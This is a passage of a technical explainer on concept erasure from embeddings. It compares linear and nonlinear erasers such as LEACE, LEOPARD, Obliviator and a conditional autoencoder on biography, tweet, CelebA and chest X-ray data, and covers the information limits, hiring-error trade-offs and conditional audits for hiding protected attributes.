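The link between the task and the attribute cannot explain this. The average |β| over the 85 pairs was about 0.1, so predicting the attribute from the task label alone would give an average AUROC of about 0.55. Among photographs with the same task label, attackers also kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the advantage over chance they had on the original embeddings.

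Erasure also barely reduced neural networks' performance on the task itself. Most of the harm to linear models came from comparisons between photographs with and without the protected attribute. These comparisons accounted for a drop in task AUROC of 0.011 to 0.014 for linear models, but only 0.0006 to 0.0017 for small neural networks. LEACE barely changed what a nonlinear model could learn from the embeddings about either the attribute or the task.

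He and colleagues use CelebA labels such as cheekbones only as stand-ins for sensitive traits, but they also found that LEACE left a medical attribute readable in chest X-rays. Developers of stronger erasers describe the same weakness. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes can still recover attributes after INLP, RLACE and LEACE. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, call existing methods vulnerable to nonlinear attackers in general.

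### When recovery affects a decision

Defenders of linear erasure can accept all these results and reply that the probe is not the model making hiring decisions. If the only later model compares one weighted sum with a cut-off, it cannot compute x₁x₂, even if a neural network could do so from the same numbers.

This matters when the training labels are prejudiced. Suppose past assessors gave every man in the four-point example b points too many and every woman b points too few, and an employer trains a model on their scores. The error in the scores is b·x₁x₂, which is uncorrelated with both x₁ and x₂, so a linear regression on x₁ and x₂ does not reproduce it. A neural network can fit the error exactly and would still favour men by 2b points.

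The reply is sound when the decision has two outcomes, the groups are about equally large, and no linear rule can identify the attribute much better than chance among the people the employer will judge. The bound on selection rates described earlier then applies, even if a stronger probe could recover the attribute.

If an attacker's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the CelebA figures imply that a decision rule using the linear attacker's score to favour one group could select the two groups at rates 5 to 8 percentage points apart. With the neural network's score, the difference could be 56 to 64 points. An employer who commits to a linear model therefore gains real protection, even though the attribute is still in the data.

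Equal averages do not guarantee the third condition, and neither does an AUROC of 0.5. In the four-point example, every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, yet an employer who selects everyone with x₁ + x₂ above 1 selects half the men and no women. The employer therefore has to check how well linear rules identify the attribute at different cut-offs, including the one used for selection.

The reply also fails when an employer combines several linear decisions. Suppose applicants must pass two tests, x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0. Each test passes half the men and half the women, so an audit of either test alone would find no disparity. But only the men at (1, 1) pass both, so the employer again takes half the men and no women.

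If an attribute is linearly erased in the middle of a neural network, later layers can still recover it because they are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, so that no layer receives the attribute in linear form. They leave open whether a network trained under this constraint would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly instead.

The defenders' argument is weakest when an organisation shares its erased representations, because the recipients choose the downstream model. He and colleagues consider a hospital that releases embeddings of its X-rays for one authorised diagnosis. A recipient may already know the protected attribute for some of the patients, perhaps from its own clinical records. It can then train a neural network on those patients to predict the attribute for the rest, without access to the eraser or the original images. For such releases,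 He and colleagues recommend either nonlinear erasure or controls outside the representation, such as access restrictions and data use agreements.

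## Erasure against nonlinear models

Linear erasure equalises only the averages, so its failure against neural networks does not show that a trait is impossible to remove. A stronger eraser could aim to give X′ the same distribution for men and women. This statistical independence would protect against every later model, including types not yet invented.

Kernel methods can summarise every kind of statistical dependence, linear or nonlinear, in one number, so an engineer can train an eraser to push that number towards zero without trying every possible probe. On biographies, a method from October 2026 reduces the accuracy of gender probes from 99% to about 56%, close to the 54% achieved by always guessing the larger group. Accuracy at predicting professions falls only from about 80% to 74%.

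### Why linear erasure in a larger feature space falls short

Early nonlinear erasers added features such as squares and products to the representation, then applied linear erasure by removing the directions that covary with A. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two rows are, makes this possible without computing the added features, even if there are infinitely many. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) uses a kernel to extend the linear eraser SAL.

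Linear erasure in a larger space protects only against models that are linear in that space, as Akbari and colleagues explain. Suppose an engineer adds the product x₁x₂ as a third feature in the four-point example from the previous section. Only the product covaries with sex, so a linear eraser deletes it and leaves x₁ and x₂ alone. A neural network can then multiply x₁ by x₂ to recover the product. Linear erasure would make the enlarged set of features independent of sex if they were roughly normally distributed, but real features need not be.

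In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) erased gender from word embeddings from which classifiers could predict it with over 99% accuracy. They erased it in the feature space of one kernel, then trained a network to turn the result back into ordinary embeddings. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using the same kernel and settings averaged 59% accuracy, but a polynomial classifier with different settings reached 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever of seven kernels and kernel mixtures they had used for erasure.

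### Spreading each group out

Rate-distortion erasers train a neural network to scatter the members of each protected group, so that people who share the attribute no longer sit close together. They measure scatter by the number of bits needed to store the rows to a given precision:

R(X′) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) X′X′ᵀ)

Here n is the number of people, d is the number of values per person, and ε is the permitted error. R is larger when the rows point in more directions.

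*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) introduces KRaM, which maximises a version of R that counts only pairs of people with the same attribute. A penalty keeps the overall R near its original value. Without it, the whole space could expand and leave the groups separable by a curved boundary. If the space shrank instead, everyone would look alike and the useful information would be lost too. For a continuous attribute, such as age, KRaM weights pairs by how similar their values are.

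Saillenfest and Lemberger reran KRaM and its predecessor FaRM for *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025). On BERT embeddings of the Bias in Bios biographies, KRaM reduced accuracy in predicting gender from 99.4% to 56.4%, but accuracy in predicting profession also fell, from 80.0% to 51.4%. FaRM reduced them to 58.8% and 55.6%. Saillenfest and Lemberger also object that these networks begin as invertible maps and become only nearly non-invertible during training. Anyone who can invert the network can recover the original representation, including the protected attribute.

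### LEOPARD: matching two distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger propose LEOPARD, which deletes dimensions until the groups' distributions match. It compares distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two people drawn at random and a similarity function k,

MMD² = average k(man, man) + average k(woman, woman) − 2 × average k(man, woman)

With a Gaussian kernel, where similarity falls smoothly with distance, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

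In the four-point example, take k = exp(−squared distance/4). Two random men, or two random women, have an average similarity of 0.568, while a man and a woman have a similarity of 0.368. MMD² is therefore 0.40, even though the groups' averages are equal. If the engineer keeps x₁ and deletes x₂, both groups are split equally between 1 and −1, and MMD² drops to zero.

LEOPARD finds such a deletion in four steps:

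1. The engineer chooses the rank r, which is the number of dimensions to keep.
2. The algorithm projects everyone onto r dimensions and computes the MMD between the groups.
3. It adjusts the projection by gradient descent to lower the MMD, with a penalty for drifting away from a true projection.
4. It replaces the result with the nearest exact projection.

LEOPARD makes a linear edit but uses a nonlinear criterion, so it can hide an attribute from neural networks as well as from linear models. A "cascaded" version runs LEACE first, because LEOPARD alone struggled to remove strong linear signals. The rank controls how much it erases. The results below are for the cascaded version on Bias in Bios, where always guessing the larger gender group is 53.5% accurate.

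| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Plotting the last two columns gives a utility-erasure curve, which shows how much task accuracy is lost with each further reduction in leakage. Going from 768 dimensions to 250 lowers gender accuracy by about 40 points and profession accuracy by 10. Going from 250 to 50 lowers gender accuracy by fewer than 6 more points and profession accuracy by another 16.

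LEOPARD did less well on DIAL, a collection of tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English, with the dialect label used as a stand-in for race. The embeddings came from DeepMoji, a model of tweets that had been fine-tuned to predict sentiment. Keeping 15 of 300 dimensions reduced race accuracy from 88.0% to 57.2%, where chance is 50%, and sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. KRaM did better on both, with race accuracy of 53.7% and sentiment accuracy of 73.9%. LEOPARD uses a projection, which can only delete whole dimensions, so it has to delete many when the attribute is spread through nonlinear patterns.

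### Obliviator and the HSIC

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) to measure dependence. Ordinary covariance asks whether X′ and A rise and fall together. HSIC asks the same about functions of them, f(X′) and g(A), and adds up the squared covariances over a complete set of such functions. An engineer can estimate it from n people as

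HSIC ≈ (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

where K holds the similarity of every pair of people in X′, L holds their similarity in A, and H subtracts averages. HSIC is large when people who are similar in X′ also tend to share the attribute. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, its true value is zero exactly when X′ and A are independent.

For a binary attribute coded 0 or 1, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)² × MMD², where p is the share of people with A = 1. LEOPARD and Obliviator therefore have the same target for a trait such as binary sex, but they differ in the edits they allow and in how they try to preserve other information.

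Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. It trains a small neural network, the encoder, to lower the HSIC between X′ and A. The same training rewards a high HSIC between X′ and the original representation, the current round's input and, where available, the task label Y.
2. It looks for functions of X′ that have zero covariance with A and covary as much as possible with the information worth keeping. An eigenvalue calculation finds them, and their values become the input to the next round.

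HSIC adds many covariances into one total, so the first step can improve that total while losing weak but useful ones. The second step realigns the representation, which makes those covariances easier to preserve in the next round. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without alternating the steps, gender and profession accuracy both fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before gender accuracy reached chance.

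Each round gives one point on the utility-erasure curve, and the last part of the curve takes the longest. On BERT representations of biographies, without task labels, Obliviator needed 22 seconds to reduce gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to chance.

Obliviator's results on DIAL depend heavily on how race and sentiment are related in the data. The researchers varied the share of African-American English among happy tweets and gave sad tweets the opposite mix.

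| African-American English among happy / sad tweets | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | At 65% race accuracy | At 55% race accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% / 40% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% / 30% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% / 20% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Removing race lowers sentiment accuracy by less than one point when the two are unrelated, and by more than 14 points in the most skewed sample. Akbari and colleagues say the loss occurs because skewed samples give a biased estimate of the true dependence. That is a problem if the wider population is balanced. But with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, the most skewed sample has a β of 0.6, so an eraser that removes race from it must also remove some information about sentiment.

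### The conditional autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham take another approach in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses the input, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. In their method the decoder also receives the protected attribute, so the encoder has no need to pass it on. Training minimises

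average ‖X − decoder(X′, A)‖² + λ × HSIC(X′, A)

The first term penalises lost information, the second penalises dependence on the attribute, and λ sets the balance. Fitting the encoder requires each person's attribute, but afterwards it takes only X as input. The method uses no task labels.

It handles the four-point example perfectly. The encoder keeps x₁, which is independent of sex. A decoder given a person's sex can work out x₁x₂ and multiply it by x₁ to recover x₂.

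Reconstruction is a principled way to preserve information. If X′ is independent of A, then

I(X; X′) = H(X | A) − H(X | X′, A)

I(X; X′) is the mutual information, the number of bits X′ conveys about X. H is the uncertainty, also in bits, that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. The eraser cannot change H(X | A), so X′ retains the most information when the last term is zero, that is, when X′ and A together determine X. HSIC, by contrast, depends on the kernel and on how the encoder scales its output, so raising the HSIC between X and X′, as Obliviator does, can favour patterns that suit the kernel over those that carry the most information.

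The Bias in Bios results for BERT embeddings compare as follows.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Probe for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Scikit-learn neural network, average of five runs |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Same |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Same |
| Obliviator without task labels | about 56% | about 56% | Five-layer neural network, highest of three runs |
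| Obliviator with task labels | about 56% | about 61% | Same |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Same |

LEOPARD was tested against a weaker probe than Obliviator in this table, so its apparent advantage is not reliable. Simai and colleagues also tested LEOPARD against the five-layer network and found that it leaked considerably more information about gender than the autoencoder or kept much less about professions. They report the best of five training runs for every method, so a typical run may do worse.

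Three other kinds of probe (a four-layer network, a nonlinear support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier) predicted gender from the autoencoder's output with between 54.3% and 56.8% accuracy on the biographies.

On DIAL tweets embedded with BERT, the same three probes predicted race with 62.4% to 64.1% accuracy in the sentiment data, where guessing gives 63.1%. Sentiment accuracy was 62% to 67%, compared with 55% for always guessing "happy". A second DIAL task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, and chance is about 50% for both race and mention. Race accuracy was 52.9% to 57.3%, down from about 80% in Akbari and colleagues' measurements before erasure, and mention accuracy was 69% to 71%. The nearest-neighbour classifier found the most race information in the mention data and the least in the sentiment data, so a test with only one kind of probe could have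 missed some.

### Does erasure cost less on more capable models?

Akbari and colleagues expected better language models to keep gender and profession more separate, so that removing gender would reduce profession accuracy less. They compared BERT with GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. GPT-2's trade-off curve resembled BERT's, while the curves for Llama and DeepSeek were better. With task labels, Obliviator removed gender from the DeepSeek embeddings with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. The researchers conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily an inherent link between gender and profession in the world.

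The rerun by Simai and colleagues supports this only in part. At about 57% gender accuracy on DeepSeek, Obliviator's variants kept 50% to 70% profession accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% on BERT, so the best result was higher on DeepSeek but the worst was lower. With the autoencoder, profession accuracy fell from 85% to 76% on DeepSeek and from 81% to 74% on BERT, so the drop was at least as large on DeepSeek even though the final accuracy was higher.

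The choice of embedding model affects how much legitimate information erasure removes, so an employer could reasonably compare several before choosing one. But if the protected attribute and the legitimate features are associated among the people themselves, a better model cannot remove that association.

### What the autoencoder's theorem assumes

The theorem of Simai and colleagues concerns an ideal solution and assumes that a person's representation is X = f(U, A), where f is one-to-one and U is all the information to be kept and is independent of A. If reconstruction is perfect and X′ is independent of A, then X′ conveys H(U) bits about X. This is all the information in U, and no deterministic eraser that achieves independence can retain more.

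The independence of U and A is a strong assumption. As the researchers acknowledge, if the two are entangled, part of U reveals A, and no eraser can preserve all of U while removing A. The formula for I(X; X′) still holds, but H(X | A) is now less than H(U) by the information that U and A share.

Perfect reconstruction can hide this loss. Suppose men average 10 points more than women on a qualification test, the scores have the same spread and shape in both groups, and X reveals both score and sex. An encoder could store only how far each score is from the average for that person's sex. The result is independent of sex, and the decoder, which also receives A, can restore every score by adding the right average, so both training terms are zero. Yet X′ is the same for a man who scored 70 and a woman who scored 60. If the gap reflects a real difference in qualification, an employer who sees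 X′ without A has lost legitimate information.

To see how quickly performance degrades, the researchers simulated people with three independent numbers to preserve and an attribute with four categories. A setting α controlled how strongly the attribute depended on the first number, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For each of nine values of α, they trained a new autoencoder on 6,000 simulated people and tested it on another 2,000.

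Probes for the attribute stayed near the 25% chance level throughout. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The first number became gradually harder to recover as α rose, though most of it survived up to α = 0.5. Because the researchers had generated the data, they could also use the decoder to change a person's attribute and compare the result with the correct answer. The squared error rose from 0.011 at α = 0 to 0.206 at α = 1, compared with about 1.5 when the representation was left unchanged.

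The simulation suggests that mild entanglement makes erasure remove somewhat more legitimate information but doesn't make it fail. However, this is an easy case because only one of the three numbers is entangled with the attribute. In a biography or an X-ray, many features may be partly entangled with it.

### How close training comes to independence

Simai and colleagues state explicitly that proving an ideal solution has good properties does not prove that training will find it. Their training problem is non-convex, so gradient descent can settle on a poor solution, and it uses a finite sample. They do prove that a small reconstruction error implies a small error in recovering U, provided that small changes in X never correspond to large changes in U. That result covers only the information kept and sets no limit on how much of A remains when HSIC is small but not zero. Akbari and colleagues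 likewise describe a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

HSIC can be small even when X′ fully reveals the protected attribute. Suppose X′ is a single number, 0.001 for every man and 0 for every woman. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, MMD² is about one millionth and HSIC is smaller still, but a decision tree with a cut-off at 0.0005 identifies everyone's sex. Obliviator and the autoencoder rescale the encoder's output during training so that the encoder can't lower HSIC just by shrinking its output, but HSIC can still miss other fine-grained patterns.

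Akbari and colleagues trained a four-layer encoder without the alternating steps. Their neural-network probes then performed at chance, while a support vector machine sensitive to very small distances reached about 80% accuracy. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural networks, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the attribute had still been present in a form the networks had failed to learn. For their main results, the researchers therefore report the highest accuracy from ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines).

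The Obliviator paper also tested whether a five-layer network could memorise the attribute in its training data. The network's training accuracy fell close to chance as erasure progressed. This is stronger evidence of erasure than low accuracy on people outside the training data, since a large network can often memorise labels even when it has learned nothing general.

Simai and colleagues tested independence directly with a permutation test. They computed the HSIC between X′ and race on held-out tweets, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see what values chance alone would produce. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size. Before erasure, the test detected dependence in every sample. The table gives the number of samples in which it still did after erasure.

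| People per sample | Mention data | Sentiment data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

At a 5% significance level, about 1 sample in 20 would show dependence by chance. The trained encoder therefore does not meet the theorem's condition, and an audit of 1,000 people would not have detected this. The remaining dependence is weak, however. Held-out HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 in the mention data and 67 in the sentiment data, and in the sentiment data none of the three additional probes beat guessing by more than one percentage point.

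## What cannot be removed without losing legitimate information

Even a perfect eraser would lose some legitimate information if the protected attribute and the task label are associated. The loss can be small, and it depends on which kind of independence the eraser is designed to achieve.

### The information bound

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) sets out the general limit. If X′ is independent of A, then

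I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | A)

That is, X′ can convey no more bits about X than remain uncertain to someone who already knows A. The proof takes three steps:

1. The chain rule for mutual information gives I(X′; X) = I(X′; A) + I(X′; X | A) − I(X′; A | X).
2. The first term on the right is zero because X′ is independent of A. The last is zero because the eraser sees only X, so X′ adds nothing about A for someone who already knows X.
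3. The remaining term, I(X′; X | A), is what X′ conveys about X to someone who knows A. It cannot exceed that person's initial uncertainty, H(X | A).

Erasing an attribute A from a representation X removes at least I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A) bits, which is the information X held about A. For a binary attribute such as sex, this minimum is at most one bit. A representation of 768 numbers can hold thousands of bits, so the bound alone gives little reason to expect serious damage.

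The harm to the task depends on which information is removed. By a similar argument, an X′ that is independent of A conveys at most H(Y | A) bits about the task label Y. In the pool of 1,000 applicants, where 60% of men and 30% of women are qualified, the uncertainty about an applicant's qualification is 0.993 bits, and knowing the applicant's sex reduces it to 0.926 bits. Perfect erasure therefore loses at least 0.067 bits of information about qualification.

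The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible rows, that they outnumber the attribute's categories, and that no row occurs in two groups, so X reveals A completely. The bound holds under much weaker assumptions, since none of the three steps above requires the groups to have separate rows. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* also assumes separate rows, but its proof of the bound, which covers deterministic erasers, does not use that assumption. The stronger assumptions matter for building an eraser that reaches the bound.

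### The perfect erasure function

The perfect erasure function gives people in different groups the same codes. If every row that occurs among men has a counterpart that is equally common among women, the function assigns one code to each pair. In the four-point example, pairing the points that share a value of x₁ gives two codes, each equally common in both sexes. The codes carry one bit of information about the original row, which equals H(X | A).

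Any pairing that matches frequencies reaches the bound, regardless of what the rows represent. Suppose half the men and half the women are qualified, and X records only sex and qualification. An eraser could pair qualified men with qualified women or with unqualified women. Both pairings hide sex and preserve one bit of information about X, but an employer can learn nothing from the second about who is qualified.

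When the groups' distributions differ, no deterministic map can reach the bound, so the method assigns codes partly at random. It picks one distribution of codes for all groups, then searches for the assignment that preserves the most information about the original rows (a "minimum entropy coupling"). Finding the best assignment is computationally hard, so the method uses a fast approximation.

Suppose again that X records only the sex and qualification of each person in the applicant pool, and that 60% of each sex must receive code 1 and 40% code 2, matching the men's qualification rates. The table compares the assignment that preserves the most information about X with one that keeps qualified people together.

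| | Most information about X | Qualified people together |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 300 qualified men, 300 unqualified women | 300 qualified men, 150 qualified women, 150 unqualified women |
| Code 2 | 200 unqualified men, 150 qualified women, 50 unqualified women | 200 unqualified men, 200 unqualified women |
| Bits about X | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Bits about qualification | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Both assignments hide sex completely. The first scores better on the method's objective but discards nearly all the information the employer wanted. If an eraser doesn't use the task label, nothing in its objective favors the second assignment.

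The loss can be smaller on real data. The researchers erased religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments and then predicted how toxic each comment was. The predictions depended less on religion than they did with earlier erasure methods, and their accuracy fell only slightly. But on real embeddings the method has to estimate how common each row is from a limited sample, so the guarantee of perfect erasure no longer strictly applies.

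### The cost in hiring errors

The same limit applies to yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 450 places, and the employer selects both groups at the same rate, so 225 of each. If 300 of the men and 150 of the women are qualified, the employer must reject at least 75 qualified men and accept at least 75 unqualified women. That is at least 150 errors, or 15% of applicants, even if the employer knows exactly who is qualified.

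Changing the number of places does not help. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under independence the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference between their qualification rates. If the employer selects a share s of each sex, the selection rate among men differs from their qualification rate by |0.6 − s|, so their error rate is at least that large. The error rate among women is likewise at least |s − 0.3|. These two bounds sum to at least 0.3 for any s.

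The number of places does affect who is misclassified. With 300 places, the employer can classify every woman correctly but must reject 150 qualified men. With 600 places, it can classify every man correctly but must select 150 unqualified women. Selecting everyone with code 1 under the second assignment in the table above gives this result, so an erased representation can reach the limit exactly.

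Since the two error rates sum to at least |β|, at least one of them is |β|/2 or more. The overall error rate can still be low if one group is small. If 900 of the applicants were men and 100 were women, and each sex's qualification rate stayed the same, an employer could select 60% of each sex and misclassify only 30 people, all of them women. The error rate would be 3% overall but 30% among women.

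This loss is specific to independence. An employer who selects exactly the 300 qualified men and 150 qualified women makes no errors and satisfies separation, because people with the same task label receive the same decision. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups, also permits a perfect predictor.

### Why an eraser cannot satisfy both standards

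He et al. prove that linear erasure cannot hide sex both in the whole pool and among equally qualified people if β is not zero and the representation keeps any linear task signal. It keeps such a signal when qualified and unqualified people still have different average rows.

Suppose 60% of men and 30% of women are qualified, and within each sex a linear score averages 10 points higher for qualified applicants than for unqualified ones. Men then average 6 points more than unqualified men, and women average 3 points more than unqualified women. Linear guardedness requires men and women to have the same average, so unqualified men must average 3 points less than unqualified women, and qualified men 3 points less than qualified women.

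After erasure, the score puts men at a disadvantage against equally qualified women. This penalty would not be uniform if the gap between qualified and unqualified people differed by sex, say 5 points among men and 10 among women, but sex would still affect the scores of qualified people.

The general proof starts with a linear score whose average depends only on qualification. It equals g₁ for qualified people and g₀ for unqualified people, regardless of sex. The averages for all men and all women then differ by β(g₁ − g₀), where β is the difference between the shares of men and women who are qualified. Guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. Since β is not zero, g₁ = g₀, and the score has no linear task signal.

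Replacing averages with whole distributions gives the known conflict between independence and separation. If X′ is completely independent of sex but still contains information about qualification, it must also contain information about sex among people with the same qualification. The same conflict therefore applies to the nonlinear erasers in the previous section and to SPLINCE, which preserves the task covariance.

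Even when β is zero, X′ can be independent of sex and still leak it completely conditional on qualification. Suppose sex and qualification are independent coin flips, and X′ is 1 for qualified men and unqualified women and 0 for everyone else. X′ alone gives no information about sex, but anyone who also knows an applicant's qualification can work out their sex exactly.

The conflict also makes a linear model less accurate at ranking qualified men above unqualified women. In the 10-point example, the average gap between these two groups shrinks to 7 points, while the gap between qualified women and unqualified men grows to 13. The gains do not make up for the losses, because the pool contains 105,000 pairs of the first kind and only 30,000 of the second. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the model ranks applicants of the same sex with an AUROC of 0.90, the formula of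 He and colleagues gives about 0.82 for the first kind of pair and 0.95 for the second. The overall AUROC is about 0.87, compared with 0.90 if the erased score carried no penalty for men.

An engineer can make this calculation before erasing anything. Across the 85 pairs of photograph labels He and colleagues studied in CelebA, the loss predicted from the original embeddings differed from the actual loss on such mixed pairs by about 0.003 AUROC on average. However, the formula greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks.

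### Erasing only what the task label does not reveal

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which aims for a linear version of separation instead of independence. It makes the average representation equal for men and women with the same task label but allows the overall averages to differ.

The method relies on splitting the covariance that LEACE removes into two parts:

Cov(X, A) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(X, Y)

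Here q is the share of people who are qualified. The covariances of X with sex among the unqualified and the qualified are c₀ and c₁, and the shares of men in those two groups are ρ₀ and ρ₁, which are 0.364 and 0.667 in the applicant pool. The last term comes entirely from the association between sex and qualification. LEACE removes the whole sum, while the task-conditional version removes only c₀ and c₁.

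The computation closely follows ordinary LEACE:

1. The engineer estimates c₀ and c₁ from people whose sex and task label are both known.
2. The eraser whitens the representation, using the covariance of the whole pool.
3. It deletes the directions of c₀ and c₁, which are at most two, and restores the original scale.

The engineer needs both labels to fit the eraser but neither to apply it, because everyone gets the same edit. Among edits that multiply by a fixed matrix and add a constant, this one meets the goal with the smallest mean squared change.

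In the earlier two-dimensional example, Cov(X, A) was (0.16, 0.12) and Cov(X, Y) was (0.20, 0). Qualification accounts for 0.303 × (0.20, 0), or about (0.06, 0), of Cov(X, A), which leaves (0.10, 0.12) within the labels. Suppose sex shifts the numbers in the same direction among the qualified and the unqualified, so there is only one direction to delete. The two erasers then compare as follows.

| | Original | After LEACE | After task-conditional LEACE |
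|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance with sex, whole pool (length) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Covariance with sex, averaged within task labels (length) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Variance in qualification that a linear model explains | 16% | 6% | 10% |

Each eraser reduces one of the first two rows to zero and leaves the other above zero, as the theorem implies. The task-conditional eraser keeps more of the task signal, but a linear model can still predict sex from the result to the extent that qualification predicts it.

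Task-conditional LEACE hides one named attribute, which is much easier than hiding every attribute except the task. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) shows that, in realistic settings where the task label is uncertain, any representation useful for its task must leak information about other attributes.

### The chest X-ray experiment

He and colleagues tested both erasers on a case with a very strong association, using the 19,237 chest X-rays described earlier, from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute to hide was whether the image showed a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. A chest tube reveals a patient's treatment history, although it is not a trait protected by discrimination law. β was about 0.77.

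RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, turned each image into 768 numbers. As in the CelebA experiment, the researchers used separate data to fit the erasers, train the attackers and test them, with no patient in more than one set. Each attacker was either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. To measure conditional leakage, the researchers also gave the attacker the diagnosis as an input and counted only comparisons between images with the same diagnosis.

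| AUROC | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, better attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube, all images, diagnosis withheld | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

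LEACE reduced the linear model's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, while the task-conditional version reduced it by only 0.042. Conditional leakage, measured among patients with the same diagnosis, was almost the same after both. The larger drop in AUROC under LEACE therefore brought no appreciable extra protection within those groups.

Most of LEACE's loss came from the penalty that the theorem predicts. LEACE reduced the linear model's AUROC from 0.949 to 0.614 for distinguishing patients who had a collapsed lung and a tube from patients who had neither. For collapsed lungs without a tube, the AUROC fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. LEACE had lowered the linear model's predictions of illness for treated patients.

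Some of the original accuracy may have come from the model using the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Task-conditional LEACE also outperformed LEACE on images without a tube (AUROC 0.854 versus 0.808), so keeping the shortcut does not fully explain its advantage.

Neither eraser stopped nonlinear attackers. Some of the leakage remained because the researchers had fitted the erasers on different patients, so they refitted them on the embeddings a hospital would release. A linear attacker then did no better than chance within each diagnosis after task-conditional LEACE, but a neural network still reached 0.655, compared with 0.740 after LEACE. Both methods equalise only averages, so they leave the nonlinear patterns described earlier. He and colleagues did not build a nonlinear eraser with a conditional target.

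One weakness of the experiment is that only 170 images showed a tube but no collapsed lung, which left about 100 for estimating one of the two directions in the 768-number representation. On new patients without a collapsed lung, the linear attacker did slightly better after task-conditional LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). An employer with few qualified women in its records would have the same problem.

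The advantage also depends on a strong association. In the third of CelebA pairs with the largest |β| (mean 0.226), task-conditional LEACE avoided about two-thirds of the linear model's loss on mixed pairs. In the third with the smallest |β|, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can delete two directions instead of one. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

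### Why two standard audits passed the leaking data

A hospital that checked the LEACE-erased embeddings in either of two common ways would have approved their release.

The first audit checks that a linear probe for the attribute has an AUROC close to 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. LEACE passes this test by construction, no matter how well the attribute can still be predicted from the representation among patients with the same diagnosis.

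The second audit compares an attack on the embeddings with prediction from the task label alone. The attack on all the erased embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, but this comparison misses what the embeddings reveal beyond the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker still reached 0.771, while an attacker trained on shuffled tube labels rarely exceeded 0.578.

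Both figures can be right because an AUROC averages over pairs of images, one with a tube and one without. In this dataset, only about 20% of these pairs share a diagnosis. In another 78%, the image with a tube shows a collapsed lung and the other image does not. These pairs dominate the average, and LEACE makes them harder to rank for an attacker who does not know the diagnosis. A recipient who knows the diagnosis can rank them without the embedding, then use the embedding to distinguish patients with and without tubes who share a diagnosis.

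Relying on the second audit would also lead to choosing the wrong eraser. The attack on all images was stronger after task-conditional LEACE (0.857) than after LEACE (0.804), because task-conditional LEACE is designed to keep what the diagnosis reveals about the protected attribute. Within diagnoses, the attack was about equally strong after either eraser.

He and colleagues recommend a conditional audit instead. The auditor gives the attackers the task label, includes nonlinear attackers, and measures the AUROC separately for each label, because an average across labels can hide a strong attack on one group. An AUROC of 0.5 within every label does not prove that nothing leaks, because a better attacker might succeed.

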